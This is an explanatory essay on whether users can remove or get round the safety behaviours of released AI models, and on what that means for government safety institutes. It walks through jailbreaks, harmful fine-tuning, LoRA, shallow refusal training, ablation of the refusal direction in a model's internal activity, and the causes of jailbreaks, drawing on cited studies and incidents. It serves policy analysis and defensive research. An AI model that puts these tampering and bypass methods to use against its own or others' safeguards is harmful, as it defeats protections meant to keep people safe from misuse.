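# Can users remove the safety behaviours of released AI models, and what does that mean for a national safety institute?

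## Safety behaviours and the ways a model is released

Large AI models, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, can write software, explain chemistry and carry out long office tasks. Some of these abilities are as useful to criminals as to anyone else. Developers therefore train their models to refuse certain requests, and put filters and monitors around them. A safety behaviour is something a model has learned in training to avoid harm, above all refusing dangerous requests. "Safeguard" is the wider term for any technical measure against misuse, whether in the model or around it.

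A national safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and advises on their risks. Examples include the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025). In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the AI Security Institute describes testing what models can do and how well their safeguards hold, both before and after release.

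How far users can get round a released model's safeguards depends largely on where the safeguards are implemented and what kind of access the developer gives. A common objection to work on safety behaviours is that users eventually get round them in any released model.

### Where abilities and refusals come from

A language model is a file of numbers called weights. The weights set how strongly each unit in a large network affects the next, and together they turn an incoming text into a prediction of the text that should follow. To train the model, an algorithm compares its output with the wanted output, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

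Developers train a model in two main stages. In the first, pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips spend weeks or months running the model through billions or trillions of examples, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field with more than 100 contributors. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal about chemistry, programming and many other subjects but is not yet an assistant. It may answer a question or continue with five more questions, since web pages contain both patterns. It also has no settled habit of refusing requests.

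Developers teach a model how to respond to requests during post-training, which takes far less computing power than pre-training but much more human labour. They show the model examples of requests and good replies. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview for policymakers from the GPT-4 period, notes that these can include replies to irresponsible requests. People or other models then score the model's own replies, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which describes that model family's safety testing, says that the company also trains its models to reason at length before they answer, and that this helps them apply its policies to the case at hand.

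The two stages overlap somewhat. Bengio and colleagues report that gains in ability increasingly come from post-training too, and some developers begin safety work in the first stage by removing dangerous material from the training text. But a model mostly acquires its knowledge before it is trained to refuse, so a model that declines to explain how to make a poison may still contain the information needed to do so.

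Developers themselves test versions of their models without safeguards, because refusals reveal little about what a model can do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. Anthropic used it, for instance, to measure how well the model could run a political influence campaign.

### Safeguards inside and outside the weights

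Refusal training changes a model's weights, so every copy of those weights has the same refusal behaviour. Bengio and colleagues describe such safeguards as "baked into the model parameters" and distinguish them from external safeguards, which are separate software or people that monitor and control the model while it runs.

The simplest external safeguard is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the operator places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user. More complex safeguards include input filters, which check the request before it reaches the model, and output filters, which check the answer before it reaches the user. These filters are often small AI models, called classifiers, that developers train to tell harmful text from harmless text.

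OpenAI's GPT-5.6 combines several safeguards. According to the news article *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, a fast classifier scans every conversation for signs of biological, chemical or computer attacks. In the two larger models of the family, a second classifier monitors the model's internal activity as it writes. If that activity looks suspicious, the classifier pauses the answer and passes it to a separate reasoning model, which releases or withholds it. A user's behaviour can also trigger an automated review of their other conversations, followed by a staff review and eventually a suspension or ban. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this approach defence-in-depth, which means using several imperfect layers so that safety does not depend on any single one. Judging how well these layers work against determined attackers requires the evidence on hosted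 models.

Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Anthropic sells Fable to the general public with extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. It gives direct access to Mythos, which has looser safeguards in those fields, only to people and organisations it has vetted. Any difference in what the two models block therefore comes from outside the weights, and Anthropic can adjust it without training a new model. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wide safety margin and accepted that its classifiers would block some harmless requests, though less often than the previous version's did at launch.

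In some cases, a safety behaviour is in the model's weights, but whoever runs the model controls whether it applies. For example, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes a model that refuses a broader range of requests from users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk.

### Jailbreaks and fine-tuning

A user who wants a forbidden answer can try changing the input or the model. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer what its safeguards are meant to block. It may need only clever wording, and it does not change the model's weights, so the next user still gets the same refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the word a little more narrowly, for prompts that get round refusal training, and reports tests of the model without the classifiers and other safeguards used in the product. Because these tests cover only one layer of safeguards,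 they can make a product look weaker than it is. Anyone comparing break rates (the share of attempts in which a tester gets a prohibited answer) needs to know which layers were switched on.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small set of examples, using the same methods the developer used in post-training. Most of it is harmless and useful. Bengio and colleagues cite legal drafting, medical notes and languages that large developers neglect. But fine-tuning can also weaken the refusals that post-training put in, sometimes unintentionally. Tampering means any change to a model's weights or internal activity that weakens its safety behaviours, whether deliberate or accidental.

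Adjusting every weight in a large model takes a lot of memory and expensive chips. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) costs less because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. A model stores its weights in large tables, and a table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns holds 16 million of them. LoRA keeps that table, W, fixed and learns a correction, BA, which is the product of two thin tables. B has 4,000 rows and 10 columns, and A has 10 rows and 4,000 columns, so together they hold 80,000 numbers, half of one per cent of the number in W. The model then computes with W + BA in place of W. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to risk, names LoRA in its review of research on removing safety training cheaply.

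### Four kinds of access

Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of access, from models that nobody outside the company can use to models whose weights, code and training data are all public. Four kinds of access matter most for removing safety behaviours. Someone might, for instance, ask a capable model to write a program that locks a hospital's files for ransom.

**Chatting with a hosted model.** A hosted model runs on computers its operator controls, and users reach it only through an app or interface. In a chat app, our extortionist can do little except type. An input filter may block the request. If it doesn't, the model will probably refuse because it was trained to. If the model starts to answer, a classifier may cut it off. The extortionist can reword the request and try for a jailbreak, but each attempt goes through an account that the operator can review and close.

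Users of a hosted model cannot change its safeguards and can only try to get around them. The developer can repair all of them. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reproduces the jailbreaks that people report, adds a mitigation and tests again. Because everyone uses the same running copy, a repair reaches all users at once, including those who do not want it.

**Calling the model through a programming interface.** An application programming interface, or API, lets a customer's software send requests to the same hosted model. OpenAI offers its November 2026 models, described in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both in its own apps and through the API. API customers have more control than app users. They write their own standing instructions for the model and can send thousands of requests from a script. They can also change some of the model's caution settings. With GPT-5.6, for example, they can supply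 their own policy on when the model must ask for confirmation before it acts on a computer, although OpenAI's rules for high-risk actions still apply.

Using the API instead of the chat app removes only a little of the protection against the extortionist. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 in its chat app, safety instructions in the app's system prompt made the model handle harmful requests better. API customers who write their own system prompt can leave such instructions out. The model's trained refusals remain, as do any filters and account checks the developer runs on API traffic. The developer can still fix safety problems as it can with the chat app, but when a customer has built a product on the API, the developer may know who that customer is but not who is using the product.

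**Fine-tuning through the developer's service.** Some developers let customers upload examples, then train a copy of the model on them and host it. Customers never hold the weights, but they can change them, and the model's refusals as a result. The extortionist could try to train a copy that no longer objects to writing malicious software. If that works, the model will accept the request that failed in the chat app. The extortionist would still have to get past any safeguards the developer keeps outside the model: checks on the uploaded examples, filters on requests and answers, and the account review.

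A developer cannot easily retrain the refusals back into every customer's copy, but it can switch a copy off or stop offering fine-tuning. OpenAI is phasing out its self-serve fine-tuning service. According to its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI closed the service to newcomers on May 7, 2026, closed it in July to customers who had not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days, and will stop accepting new training jobs from anyone on January 6, 2027. Existing copies will keep running until OpenAI retires the underlying model. The page does not present these changes as a safety measure. The newest models already seem to be excluded from the service, since the *GPT-6.2 Astra* entry in TrustList's software directory lists fine-tuning as unsupported.

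An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. (People often call such models open source, but most of their developers keep the training code and data private.) For its gpt-oss models, OpenAI points users to a public collection on the website Hugging Face and offers guides to running the models on their own machines and, where the software supports it, fine-tuning them. Researchers and small firms gain a lot from this because they can study a model closely, adapt it, and keep sensitive data on their own computers.

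The extortionist also gains, because the download includes the model's trained refusals but not the developer's filters, monitors and account checks. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* says that businesses will in some contexts have to build extra safeguards to match the protection in its hosted products, and an extortionist has no reason to build them. Where a release does include a filter, Clifford notes, changing a few lines of code is often enough to disable it. The extortionist can then try any number of jailbreaks against the trained refusals with no one watching, or remove the refusals by fine-tuning. After that, the only limits are what the model can do and what else the attack requires.

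After such a release, the developer can do almost nothing to fix the model. OpenAI acknowledges in its model card that it can neither add mitigations nor revoke access once the weights are out. A developer can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone switch to it. Websites can take a model down, which according to Bengio and colleagues is a real obstacle for casual wrongdoers, but a motivated person can still find a copy saved or posted elsewhere. Any protection against the extortionist therefore has to be in the weights on the day of release. The developer can make refusals hard to train away, or keep the model from learning what the extortionist would need.

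A company can also host an open-weight model behind its own filters. The filters protect customers of that service, but a user who dislikes them can download the same weights and run the model unfiltered. Other models are available only through a company's service, which remains true only while their weights are secret. These models are, on average, more capable than those free to download, and thieves who copied their weights could strip out the refusals. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft.

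## What the claim says, premise by premise

People usually make the objection in a sentence or two. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, calls one version of it common: anyone can strip the guardrails from a downloadable model, sometimes in minutes, so the model a government tests is not the model criminals run. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, sets out the argument in order to reject it. Stretched to cover every released model and the institutes that test them, it has four premises:

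1. Whatever a developer does before release, users can reliably remove or get round the model's safety behaviours.
2. The altered model keeps its dangerous abilities.
3. Protection that will eventually fail is worth little.
4. A safety institute's worth lies in checking that released models behave safely.

Therefore a safety institute is worth little.

Developers concede much of the first premise. In June 2026 the US government learned of a reported jailbreak of Anthropic's Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, and barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality on the spot, so it took the model offline for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). In a statement that day, reprinted in *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (Davison, 2026), the company said it suspects that no developer can currently make a model perfectly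 resistant to jailbreaks. It also thinks someone will likely eventually find universal jailbreaks, which can be reused for most harmful requests in a domain.

The order of training supports the premise about dangerous abilities, because models acquire most of their knowledge before they are trained to refuse requests. According to a commentary from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, a model's capability limits how much it could help a terrorist, while its guardrails and disposition affect how much of that help it gives.

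The premise about failing protection is most persuasive for irreversible harms. In *Un-Jailbreakable AI Models Aren't a Thing*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel points out that nobody can patch a released pathogen and that the attacker needs to succeed only once. The institute tests a model as it stands on a particular day. If users strip out the refusals a week later, its findings about those refusals don't apply to the version a criminal would use.

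The argument needs all four premises, and its words must keep the same meaning throughout. If "reliably" means only that some expert will eventually find some way in, the first premise is almost certainly true. But a safeguard that fails only in that sense might still stop nearly everyone else for years, and it is hard to see why that would be worth little. Computer security rests on this idea. Americans for Responsible Innovation says that vulnerabilities will always exist, so defenders try to make attacks more difficult, expensive and risky. If "reliably" instead means that any novice can find a way in within an afternoon, the safeguard would be worth little, but the first premise becomes a much stronger claim that could be true of some models and false of others.

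### "Remove" and "get round"

Removing a safety behaviour means changing the model's weights so that it no longer has that behaviour. The change lasts through every later conversation with that copy of the model, including conversations with anyone else who receives it. A user who gets round a safety behaviour instead obtains a forbidden answer without changing the weights, and the effect lasts for one conversation.

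People can remove a model's safety behaviours if they can download its weights or train a copy through the developer's service. A team led by the University of Waterloo could modify all 21 open-weight models it tested (*Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*). If users can only send requests to a model, the claim has to rest entirely on getting round its refusals. The second premise then has to change too, because there is no altered model. It becomes the premise that a jailbroken model answers about as well as it would without safeguards.

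While it works, a universal jailbreak has nearly the same effect as removing a model's safety behaviours. In 2025, VentureBeat quoted Anthropic's researchers as writing that such jailbreaks effectively turn a model into one without any safeguards. The main difference from an altered copy is that the operator of a hosted model can still block the jailbreak.

### "Reliably"

A "reliable" attack could mean one where at least one input or alteration works at least once. It could also mean one that works every time, one that works on every kind of request in a domain such as biology, or one that takes little money, time and skill.

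The premise that vulnerabilities exist is the easiest to establish. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues in the center's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) that every model is vulnerable in principle. A model learns from examples which requests to answer and which to refuse. Better examples reduce its mistakes, but no model judges every request correctly, and there will always be some harmful requests that it answers.

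Anthropic distinguishes jailbreaks mainly by breadth. A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer only borderline requests or those in the safety margin, which are probably harmless but blocked by the company's classifiers. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets the model to do one specific dangerous thing, and a universal jailbreak gets it to do a whole class of them. Anthropic put the reported jailbreak of Fable in the minor category, and said that several less capable models could find the same software flaws. The government evidently took it more seriously. There is no agreed scale, so the two sides could use "jailbreak" for very different levels of danger.

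In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks in cybersecurity. Raters score each jailbreak on four things: how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to turn into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A jailbreak that works on the first or second try scores higher on ease of use than one that needs skilled prompting and many retries.

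The first score depends on what else is available at the time. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a software flaw. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when the flaw was new, assuming no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak now gets the lowest rating because every scanner detects the flaw.

CNAS proposes a similar scale, but with a separate score for what it calls depth, which is whether the jailbreak works for a single question, a long conversation, or an AI agent carrying out an extended task. A jailbreak that lasts for only one exchange may not get someone far if they want help with a whole project.

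### "Users" and "eventually"

The users in the first premise may be experts, novices or customers who mean no harm. Anthropic's scale separates two kinds of expertise, skill in the dangerous subject, such as hacking, and skill with language models, including finding jailbreaks. A person can be excellent at extracting answers about chemistry from a model but unable to tell which are correct.

Novices do not always have to remove a model's guardrails themselves. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, the website Hugging Face already hosts thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models with the guardrails deliberately removed. Once one expert has shared such a version, any novice only has to find a copy and run it. People can also share jailbreaks for hosted models, but the more widely they share them, the more likely the operator is to find out.

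"Eventually" can mean hours or years, depending on what counts as success. Anthropic says that before Fable 5 went on sale, governments, companies and its own staff attacked the model's safeguards for thousands of hours and found no universal jailbreak. Yet CNAS, drawing on Anthropic's account of the tests, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours. Calendar time also depends on who is testing. Ten experts can put in a thousand hours in a few weeks, while a lone amateur might need a year, or longer if the operator closes suspicious accounts.

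### Some hard cases

If a tester gets one bad answer in 500 tries, an attack exists, but whether the safeguard has failed in any more serious sense depends on how many tries an attacker gets. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1 in 500, that chance is 63 per cent after 500 tries and 95 per cent after 1,500. Goertzel uses this kind of reasoning to argue that security claims should cover whole campaigns of prompts, since a leak that occurs once in a thousand tries is nearly certain to occur for someone who tries a few thousand times.

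The formula overstates an attacker's chances against a hosted model because it assumes that tries are independent. A filter that catches a request will tend to catch it again, and the operator may close the account after the twentieth attempt. At this rate, a project that needs 20 forbidden answers would take about 10,000 tries. Someone running an open-weight model at home may be able to make that many just by leaving a script running, so a safeguard with the same break rate can be fairly strong on a hosted model but weak on an open-weight one.

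If a bypass works for two days before the developer fixes it, users have got round the safeguard without removing it. Two days may be enough to get one piece of information, which the user then keeps, but not to get daily help with a long project. The fix may also block harmless requests. After the Fable episode, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also stopped more harmless requests during ordinary programming. If a new bypass turns up every week, the important measures are the share of the time that at least one bypass works and how many people know about it.

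**A stripped copy answers everything, but badly.** The first premise holds because the copy no longer refuses. The second fails because the copy has also lost much or all of its dangerous ability. A test that counts only refusals would still record a complete success for the attacker. Such a jailbreak scores lower on Anthropic's scale, because if only some of the answers are good and it takes an expert to pick them out, the attacker still has to supply the expertise that the model was supposed to replace.

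**A firm fine-tunes a model for its own harmless purposes and weakens the refusals by accident.** This is still tampering. It fits the first premise fairly well, since a user has removed a safety behaviour, but fits the conclusion badly. The firm presumably wants its product to behave safely and would want to know that it no longer does. Testing is useful to such a firm because refusals are fragile.

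**A model may never have refused in the first place.** *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, an article in The Next Web, reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the tasks that the safety non-profit SaferAI set it in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. Users had nothing to remove, so the first premise does not apply. A government would still want to know how capable such a model is. The premise that an institute's worth lies in checking for safe behaviour leaves out assessing capability, which institutes also do. Australia's AI Safety Institute, for instance, monitors emerging capabilities and real-world harms.

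### Who holds versions of the claim

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, made an early case for part of the argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argues that nobody can make a general-purpose model that is impossible to misuse, just as nobody can make such a computer or pen. He says the only way to prevent misuse is to withhold the model itself and offer a narrow service such as ChatGPT. He thinks this would make matters worse, because the few people with full access would gain enormous power over everyone else, and those left out would have a strong incentive to steal a model or train their own. He would prefer governments to regulate what people do with models rather than how developers build them.

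Howard is writing about guarantees, and a single successful attack breaks a guarantee, so he needs only the weakest sense of "reliably". His argument is a strong objection to a law that requires developers to prove a model safe, but it doesn't establish how many people a decent safeguard would stop.

A year later, in *What policy makers need to know about AI*, Howard (2024) went further, saying that a few hours of fine-tuning on one modest computer can entirely change the behaviour of any model. His example is a version of the Chinese model Qwen 2 that outside developers fine-tuned for about 0.03 per cent of the original training time. Qwen 2 had called Taiwan an inseparable part of China, while the altered version called it a sovereign state whose status is in dispute. The example shows a large change from very little training, but it does not test whether an altered model can still do difficult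 science.

Howard does not draw the conclusion about institutes from any of this. In the 2023 essay he wants people to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, with safety checks and audits beforehand in some cases. He also wants more expertise inside policy-making bodies, which otherwise have little choice but to defer to industry. In 2024 he distinguishes releasing a model's weights from deploying a system that uses them, and says deployed systems can be carefully tested. Howard (2024), in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, a letter opposing a Californian bill, also asks for money for government agencies to build AI expertise and monitor risks, which is close to what a safety institute does.

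Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, a non-profit AI security group, take a starker view of the first two premises. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, they advise companies and policymakers to treat the release of any fine-tunable model as also releasing its "evil twin", which is equally capable and can be used for any malicious purpose within its abilities. This advice does not cover hosted models that customers cannot train, and OpenAI is now closing its self-serve training service. The advice applies only until someone discovers safeguards that withstand tampering.

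If every such release comes with a twin, a government has more reason to find out what the twin can do. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the twin paper, built software for this purpose and described it in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025). FAR.AI's introduction to the software, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, lists safety evaluators among its intended users. CNAS is also pessimistic about jailbreaks and supports a bigger role for government. It wants the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency to run a permanent process for collecting reports of jailbreaks, reproducing the jailbreaks, testing them on other companies' models and rating their severity.

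Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher in Washington, comes closest to making the full argument. In August 2026 he defended the Trump administration's decision to leave open-weight models out of a voluntary federal testing scheme. He writes in the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* that users will turn each release into thousands of variants, so a federal test of the original could be out of date within days and still give users a misleading impression of official approval. But he also wants developers of open-weight models to publish capability evaluations that others can reproduce, and government testers to concentrate on models that can act in the world, with the tools, permissions and network access they will actually have.

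## Why trained refusals can be undone

Most weaknesses in trained refusals come from how developers train them. Refusal training changes how a model answers certain requests but removes little of what it learned in pre-training. Researchers who want more robust refusals have measured how small this change is and which part of an answer it affects.

### How deep refusal training goes

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, then picks one. Researchers can compare two models by giving both the same unfinished text and measuring how much their probabilities for the next token differ.

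In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the base and refusal-trained versions of two small open-weight models, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. They paired each of 330 harmful requests with a harmful answer, then used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how much the two versions' predictions differed at every token of that answer. If the refusal-trained version gives possible next token i the probability pᵢ and the base version gives it qᵢ, the divergence is the sum of pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ) over all possible next tokens. It is zero when the predictions are the same and grows as they differ more.

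The trained model's predictions diverged from the base model's much more for the first few tokens than for later ones. Once a harmful answer was under way, the trained model predicted the next word much as the base model did. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment, where alignment means training a model to behave as its developer intends.

In the same study, the base models gave far fewer harmful answers when their responses started with the first few words of a refusal. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the requests without this opening and to between 2.1 and 16.4 per cent with it, depending on the wording. Gemma's rate fell from 85.4 per cent to between 1.0 and 14.1 per cent. The base models had seen many refusals in their training text and could complete one that had been started for them. Refusal training can therefore get good results by teaching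 a model little more than how to begin a refusal.

Refusal training is fragile when it only makes a model less likely to start a harmful answer. Suppose, for illustration, that a base model has a 90 per cent chance of starting a harmful answer and, once started, a 90 per cent chance of finishing it. Training cuts the chance of starting to 0.1 per cent but doesn't change the chance of finishing. The model now gives a harmful answer 0.09 per cent of the time, so a tester who only sends it harmful requests will find almost nothing wrong. But if anything gets the answer started, the model is still 90 per cent likely to finish it.

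Ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn more than how to begin a refusal. People who write example refusals do not write half a harmful answer and then stop. When training scores the model's own answers, nearly all of them soon begin with a refusal, which leaves few harmful continuations to penalise. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical reason. Training adjusts a model most where its predictions are most wrong. The usual method raises the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If a base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 5 per cent, 1 − p is 0.95. If it gives a later word 99 per cent, because the refusal is well under way, 1 − p is only 0.01.

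Lyu and colleagues prove a general version of this for an idealised base model in which the probability of each next word rises almost to 1. The probability stays lower in real models because a refusal can be phrased in many ways. In Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, it rose sharply after the opening but stayed well short of 1, so the proof describes only a tendency in these models.

Qi and colleagues then tried to make the refusals deeper. They trained the Llama chat model further on 256 examples of answers that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal, mixed with ordinary requests to keep the model useful. The divergence at later tokens rose greatly, while the model's score on a general helpfulness test fell from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent. The table shows how often each class of attack produced a harmful answer in their tests.

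| Class of attack | Original model | After deeper training |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing the first 5 tokens of the answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Forcing the first 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adding computer-optimised text to the request (two test sets) | 36.5% and 65.6% | 18.4% and 19.0% |
| Varying how the model picks its tokens (two test sets) | 54.9% and 84.3% | 11.3% and 1.0% |

The deeper training helped against all of these attacks, though optimised text still worked nearly a fifth of the time. It helped much less against fine-tuning. The new model kept its refusals better after fine-tuning on harmless material, but it remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples.

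Shallow refusals help explain why fine-tuning works so fast. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the original Llama chat model on harmful examples, six small updates raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent, and the probabilities of the opening tokens changed most. In a separate experiment, they kept the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values during this kind of fine-tuning, and the rate rose to only 4.6 per cent, compared with 88.9 per cent without the constraint. This is good evidence that the refusals depended on those first tokens. The constraint protects a model only when the developer runs the fine-tuning, because someone training a downloaded copy can leave it out.

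Those models date from 2023 and 2024, but *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes the alignment of current models as shallow. It proposes having the model assess each request explicitly before answering, so that the effect of training is spread across the assessment instead of resting on a few words of apology. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a training method that affects more of the answer itself. Averaged over three models, its measure of how strongly training suppresses unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for a standard method. Even this may not be enough, because Lyu and colleagues found that a model can start giving a harmful answer after a long refusal. They argue that training should teach the model to break off a harmful answer at any point.

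In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) found that switching reasoning on made none of four open-weight reasoning models better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The four included OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, although OpenAI says that reasoning helps its models apply its policies. Switching reasoning on changed the usual outcome for at most 30 per cent of requests. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to predict whether a model would refuse, using the model's internal activity at the first token of its reasoning. The classifier was right 76 to 88 per cent of the time, on a measure where guessing scores 50. After the first fifth of the reasoning, the outcome rarely changed.

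Ri and colleagues point out that an early decision is not a fault in itself, because some requests are easy to judge. All four models are fairly small, and larger hosted ones may use their reasoning better. Still, a long passage of careful-sounding reasoning is weak evidence that a model has weighed a request.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, give a statistical reason why further training undoes refusals before it undoes general knowledge. They treat a model as a compressor of its training data, since a model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits. Suppose a developer trains a model on a very large dataset and then on a small one, and someone else then trains it on a little new data of a different kind. They prove that the model's fit to the small dataset worsens faster than its fit to the large one, by a factor proportional to the ratio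 of their sizes. If the pre-training data is 10,000 times larger than the safety data, the new data damages the safety training roughly 10,000 times as fast as it damages what the model learned in pre-training.

The proof rests on an assumption about how the data is distributed, which Ji and colleagues name as its main weakness. Their experimental results agree with its conclusion. They trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on varying amounts of safe conversation and then on smaller amounts of unsafe conversation. The models with the most safety training started out safest but lost that safety fastest. The initial drop was also faster in larger models and in models with more pre-training, although the largest model in that comparison had only 7 billion weights. Ji and colleagues suggest cleaning the pre-training data as one remedy, but consider it expensive.

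### How models represent refusal

While a model processes a request, its internal activity at each step is a long list of numbers. Researchers treat this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, so a "direction" is a pattern of change across the whole list. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction controlled refusal in the models they studied. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, recounts that removing this direction suppressed refusals of harmful requests, while adding it made the models refuse harmless ones.

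*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) later reported families of directions that control refusal in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3. These families form cones with up to five dimensions, so an attacker or a defender could work with many different directions.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 groups of requests that a model might decline. Some were harmful, some were too vague to answer, and some asked for things the model could not do. Each group had its own direction, and most pairs of directions had a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet strengthening any one of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused,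 for instance by citing a policy or by asking for more detail.

Suppressing refusal gave a less uniform result. When Joad and colleagues removed the direction linked to safety, refusals of harmful requests collapsed, but the models still declined roughly 30 to 50 per cent of requests that were vague or beyond their abilities. Removing a direction computed from all the groups together suppressed refusals in every group. The more complicated structure did not make refusal much harder to switch off, at least in the three models they tested, each with at most 9 billion weights.

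A change that removes a model's refusals in English may leave some refusals in other languages intact. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports that the refusal direction computed from English requests closely matched the one for Belarusian. But it was almost unrelated to the one for Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia, at the point in the network where the researchers measured them. In Bashkir, the refusal signal was strongest at a much later stage of processing.

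Some newer safety methods try to make refusal harder to remove by spreading it across several directions. In *Fool's Gold*, a Microsoft paper on protecting open-weight models, Russinovich (2026) agrees that this kind of refusal takes more effort to strip, but he also reports that stripped copies of essentially every popular open-weight model appear within days of the model's release.

Recognising harm and refusing to help appear to be separate processes inside a model. *Minionese* cites a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues that found one direction in a model's internal activity for harmfulness and another for refusal. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model's activity still marks the request as harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that this signal becomes clearer as a harmful answer gets longer, though it is much clearer at certain special tokens than in the words of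 the answer. Developers of hosted models may therefore be able to catch harmful answers that the model fails to refuse by running a classifier on its internal activity, like the one OpenAI runs on its larger GPT-5.6 models.

### Two causes of jailbreaks

Shallow training explains how an answer can go wrong once it has begun. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why some requests get a model to begin answering at all: competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

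Competing objectives arise because developers train a model to predict text well, follow instructions and avoid harm, all at once. These goals usually agree, but a user can write a request that the model can refuse only by disobeying an instruction that is harmless in itself or by producing very unlikely text. The model then cannot meet all of its goals, and it sometimes gives a harmful answer.

Wei and colleagues trace this to the training target. The method behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, on which the company based GPT-4, rewards good answers but penalises a model for moving far from its base version. The penalty helps preserve the model's abilities but limits how much safety training can change it. To test their explanation, Wei and colleagues reversed the instructions in one family of jailbreaks so that the instructions no longer conflicted with refusing. The reversed versions produced no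 prohibited answers on the main test set.

Mismatched generalisation arises because safety training covers far fewer languages, formats and subjects than pre-training. As a result, the model can understand and answer some requests without having learned to refuse anything like them.

This gap can widen as models improve. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not understand one kind of disguised request, so it could not give a harmful answer. GPT-4 understood these requests and answered some of them. A weaker filter cannot flag a message that only the stronger model can understand. Wei and colleagues conclude that safety mechanisms need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect, which they call safety-capability parity.

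The tests covered GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, the leading models of early 2023. For each of 32 harmful requests drawn from the developers' red-teaming, at least one of the jailbreaks worked on each model. Claude v1.3 resisted every attack based on role play, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against them, but other kinds of attack worked. The researchers counted any on-topic answer as a success and did not score its accuracy, so the results show that the models stopped refusing but give little evidence of how useful the answers were.

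Wei and colleagues could not inspect how either company had trained its models, so their evidence for the two causes is indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls their account a prominent hypothesis and says researchers do not fully understand why particular jailbreaks work. Recent results do fit it, however. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two versions of a small reasoning model with extra safety training. Both refused every harmful request that appeared openly in a long text, but they were less reliable when they had to work out the harmful aim from scattered pieces, so their ability to draw inferences had gone further than their training in when to refuse.

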